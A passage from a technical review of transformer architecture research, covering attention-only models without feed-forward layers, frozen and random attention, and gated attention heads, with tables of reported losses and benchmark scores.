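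*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* argues that normalization is exactly neutral, because under mild conditions it leaves the rank of the centred vectors unchanged. The two results are compatible, because exact rank is a poor measure of how similar vectors are. For example, the vectors (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) are almost identical but have rank two. For the same reason, the paper's theorem that residual connections raise the rank does not by itself rule out nearly identical vectors.

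### Feed-forward weights moved into attention

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removed the feed-forward layers from a transformer and gave each attention head extra key and value vectors. These persistent vectors are learned during training and are the same for every text. Each head divides its attention between them and the tokens.

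The resulting models performed about as well as standard ones. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, a model with 39 million parameters needed 1.01 bits per character, compared with 1.02 for a standard transformer of the same size. On the similar text8 test, a model with 114 million parameters needed 1.08 bits, compared with 1.07 for a standard transformer with 209 million.

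However, persistent vectors are nearly equivalent to a feed-forward layer. Each key and its value act like a neuron in Geva and colleagues' account, with softmax in place of ReLU. Three such constants were enough for the head described earlier to compute XOR. The experiment therefore shows that softmax can supply the nonlinearity that usually comes from ReLU, but it doesn't test attention between tokens on its own.

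Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the model without persistent vectors, and it performed poorly. But removing the vectors also left it with only 38 million parameters in its attention layers, so its smaller size may explain the result.

### Three ways to match the models

Removing feed-forward layers reduces a model's parameters, its computation per token and its number of nonlinear steps all at once. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, a July 2026 preprint by Henry Ndubuaku and colleagues at the company Cactus Compute, separates these effects by comparing one attention-only design with three standard models, each matched to it in a different respect.

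In this design, a feed-forward layer has as many parameters as four attention layers, so four standard blocks, each with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, have as many parameters as 20 attention layers. The 20 attention layers need about twice as much computation as the four blocks, because each attention layer also compares pairs of tokens, which adds computation but no parameters. The attention-only model has 24 million parameters and uses about 0.40 billion operations per token in training.

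| Standard model matched for | Blocks | Parameters (millions) | Billion operations per token | Extra loss of the attention-only model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 | 0.72 | 0.470 |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 | 0.39 | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24 | 0.20 | about 0.0055 |

The loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 nats. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a gap of 0.47 nats means that the standard model gives the correct token a probability 1.6 times as high, as a geometric average. The factor is 1.3 for a gap of 0.263 nats and 1.0055 for a gap of 0.0055 nats.

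The attention-only model has less than a third as many parameters as the model of the same depth with feed-forward layers, so the gap of 0.47 nats reflects both the missing feed-forward layers and the much smaller size. When the researchers added attention layers until the parameter counts matched, almost all of the gap disappeared.

The smallest gap comes from two pairs of training runs, with differences of 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In a third pair, the attention-only model was ahead by 0.049 nats because the standard model's training became unstable near the end. Two runs that should have been equivalent differed by 0.0015 nats, so the small gap in the first two pairs is probably real.

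With matched parameters, the gap narrowed with more training, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion, with separate models trained for each budget. With training fixed at 31.5 billion tokens, the gap stayed near 0.02 nats as the models grew from 16 million to 57 million parameters, not counting token vectors. The researchers did not train the larger pairs longer, so they do not know whether those gaps would also shrink.

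They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model, which strengthens the comparison. They also tried attention-only models with 8, 20, 32 and 48 layers at a fixed number of parameters, and 20 layers worked best. They report no such search for the standard model, which has only four blocks. A narrower, deeper standard model with 24 million parameters might do better, and the true gap would then be larger.

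The attention-only models also showed no sign of rank collapse. With 20 layers, the effective rank of the vectors, which measures how many directions they occupy, was at least 173 out of a possible 512 in every layer. Removing the residual connections did far more damage, raising the loss by 0.75 nats.

### Where the remaining gap lies

The main training corpus, SYNTH, is synthetic and rich in reasoning. Each document has a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, so the researchers could measure the gap separately for each part:

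| Part of the document | Share of tokens | Gap after 31 billion tokens | Gap after 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.8% | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.008 | −0.004 |
| Answer | 35.9% | 0.011 | −0.007 |

A negative gap means the attention-only model did better. After the longer training, it was behind only on the questions, where there is little earlier text to draw on. The models had already seen nearly all of these documents in training, so the figures show where the gap occurs but do not measure performance on new text.

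Before measuring the gap, the researchers had registered a prediction that it would be largest on answers that require memorized facts, but that prediction was wrong. They then proposed that feed-forward layers mainly help when the context offers little and the model must rely on knowledge stored in its weights. Most web text is like this, so they registered a new prediction that the gap on such text would be between 0.02 and 0.05 nats. They trained a new pair on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and measured a gap of 0.040 nats.

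The lower end of that range was easy to reach, because the gap on the synthetic corpus was already 0.019 nats after about the same amount of training. Still, the measured gap was twice that, which supports the revised account.

The standard model's advantage at the start of a text could come from extra computation as well as stored knowledge. A head has few vectors to weight there, so softmax can do little, while the standard model can still apply thousands of neurons. Either cause would make the gap larger on web text.

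All of these results come from models with at most 87 million parameters, about one two-thousandth the size of GPT-3, trained on at most 105 billion tokens. Every model except the web-text pair was trained on the same synthetic corpus. The researchers expect a wider gap for larger models on text that requires more stored knowledge.

### Similar loss does not mean the same functions

Two models can have nearly the same average loss and still behave differently. On the synthetic corpus, the models matched for parameters differed by about 0.3% in loss, but they differed much more on two standard tests, SciQ (multiple-choice science questions with a supporting passage) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

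| Training text | Test | Attention-only | Standard, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 105 billion tokens | SciQ | 74.2% | 66.1% |
| Synthetic, 105 billion tokens | LAMBADA | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| Web pages, 31.5 billion tokens | SciQ | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Web pages, 31.5 billion tokens | LAMBADA | 20.3% | 18.1% |

The attention-only model's large lead on SciQ disappeared when both models were trained on web pages, and its deficit on LAMBADA became a lead. The 87-million-parameter standard model had by far the lowest loss on the synthetic corpus but scored only 63.0% on SciQ. We therefore cannot infer from average loss which functions a model has learned, or even which of two models will do better on a particular task.

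The extra attention layers also add nonlinear steps. With eight heads per layer, the attention-only model has 160 heads, compared with 32 in the standard model with the same number of parameters. This gives it many more chances to combine conditions through attention scores.

The experiment does not show how the attention-only model uses its heads. They might compute what the missing neurons would have computed, as in Huben and Morris's construction, or they might solve the prediction task in a different way. The weight matrices offer one clue. In standard models, the output matrices of the feed-forward layers gain stable rank (a measure of how many directions a matrix uses strongly) through most of training. In the attention-only models, the output projections of the attention layers do so. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the attention layers now store the knowledge. That is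 plausible, but matrices whose stable rank grows in similar ways can compute different functions.

Nor does the result show that feed-forward layers do little in a standard model, which can divide the work between its two components.

### Frozen and random attention

The converse experiment is to limit what attention can learn while training the feed-forward layers as usual. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained three altered versions of a standard transformer. (Yihe Dong is also the first author of the paper on rank collapse.)

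The first version keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else, but its attention patterns still depend on the text. The second freezes the feed-forward layers at their random starting values. The third, called MixiT, replaces the attention weights with a fixed random matrix, so the attention pattern is the same for every text.

| Model | Retrieval | Repeated lookup | Ten-digit addition | Memorization, bits per trained parameter | Loss on web text |
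|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.99% | 98.58% | 2.98 | 3.05 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97.01% | 96.73% | 100% | 2.25 | 3.16 |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 100% | 99.89% | not given | 1.13 | not given |
| Fixed random pattern | 11.24% | 48.58% | 100% | 2.18 | 4.08 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of up to 30 pairs and must then give the partner of one item. In repeated lookup, it must follow a chain of these lookups, as in the $m$-hop induction task.

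In MixiT, as in the common account of transformers, attention is a fixed weighted sum and the feed-forward layers supply all the nonlinearity except for normalization. MixiT adds ten-digit numbers without error, and it classifies restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for a standard transformer. A fixed pattern is enough for addition because the digits are always in the same places. But MixiT fails at retrieval, where the position to read from depends on the text. Its loss on web text is also about one nat higher than the standard transformer's.

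The version with frozen queries and keys does much better, even though its matrices are random too. Training can adjust the token vectors and earlier layers so that the random matrices produce useful attention scores. Dong and colleagues found an induction head in one of these models. They also prove that one layer of this kind, with enough heads and a trained feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, provided each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. The model's success shows that the query and key matrices need little training. It doesn't show that attention can work without its nonlinearity, because the model still uses the softmax.

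Frozen feed-forward layers still apply thousands of random neurons at every position. Hänni and colleagues' theorem shows that if a random layer is wide enough, the AND of any two input features can be read from its output. A nearly perfect score on lookup tasks by a model with frozen feed-forward layers is therefore weak evidence that attention can do these tasks without neurons.

Freezing the feed-forward layers did the most damage to memorization. The task was to learn 262,144 random pairs, each with one of 512 possible values. A small standard model learned all of them, but it got only 19% right with frozen feed-forward layers and 69% with frozen queries and keys. Freezing the feed-forward layers halved the number of trained parameters, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because the bits stored per trained parameter also fell, from 2.98 to 1.13. Trained attention matters too, since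 the standard model stored more per parameter than any of the altered versions.

### A nonlinear step inside the head

Researchers can also leave both components in place and make the attention heads more nonlinear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each entry of a head's weighted sum by a gate before the output projection:

$$\text{gated head}(x)_i = W_O \Big( \sigma(G x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j \Big)$$

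Here $G$ is a trained matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the vector at the reading position. If a gate's input is 5 when some condition holds at that position and −5 otherwise, the gate is 0.993 or 0.007. The head therefore passes on what it gathered only when the condition holds.

Qiu and colleagues tested this in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. The gates lowered its average perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the loss, from 6.026 to 5.761, a drop in loss of about 0.045 nats. Using the same 201 million extra parameters for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they made the feed-forward layers narrower to offset the parameters added by the gates. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, perplexity was still slightly lower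 with the gates (6.130) than without them (6.180).

They attribute the gains partly to nonlinearity. The gate puts a nonlinear step between the value matrix and the output projection, which otherwise act as one linear map. But their own comparisons make this explanation less certain:

| Change to the head's weighted sum | Nonlinear step added | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 6.026 |
| Apply SiLU to each entry | yes | 5.975 |
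| Multiply by trained constants | no | 5.917 |
| Add a linear function of the reading position's vector | no | 5.882 |
| Normalize each head's output | yes | 5.847 |
| Multiply by gates that depend on the input | yes | 5.761 |

Multiplying by trained constants is a linear operation, and the output projection could absorb the constants without changing the function. Since the constants don't let the model compute anything new, their benefit must come from easier training, rather than from nonlinearity as Qiu and colleagues suggest. Two linear changes also helped more than adding SiLU, so nonlinearity alone cannot explain the benefit of gating.

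Their other explanation is that the gates are mostly close to zero, which lets a head discard gathered information that isn't useful for the current token. When they restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, perplexity rose to 5.900. The gates also reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gated head with nothing to copy can multiply its output by a number near zero, so a reference token is less necessary.
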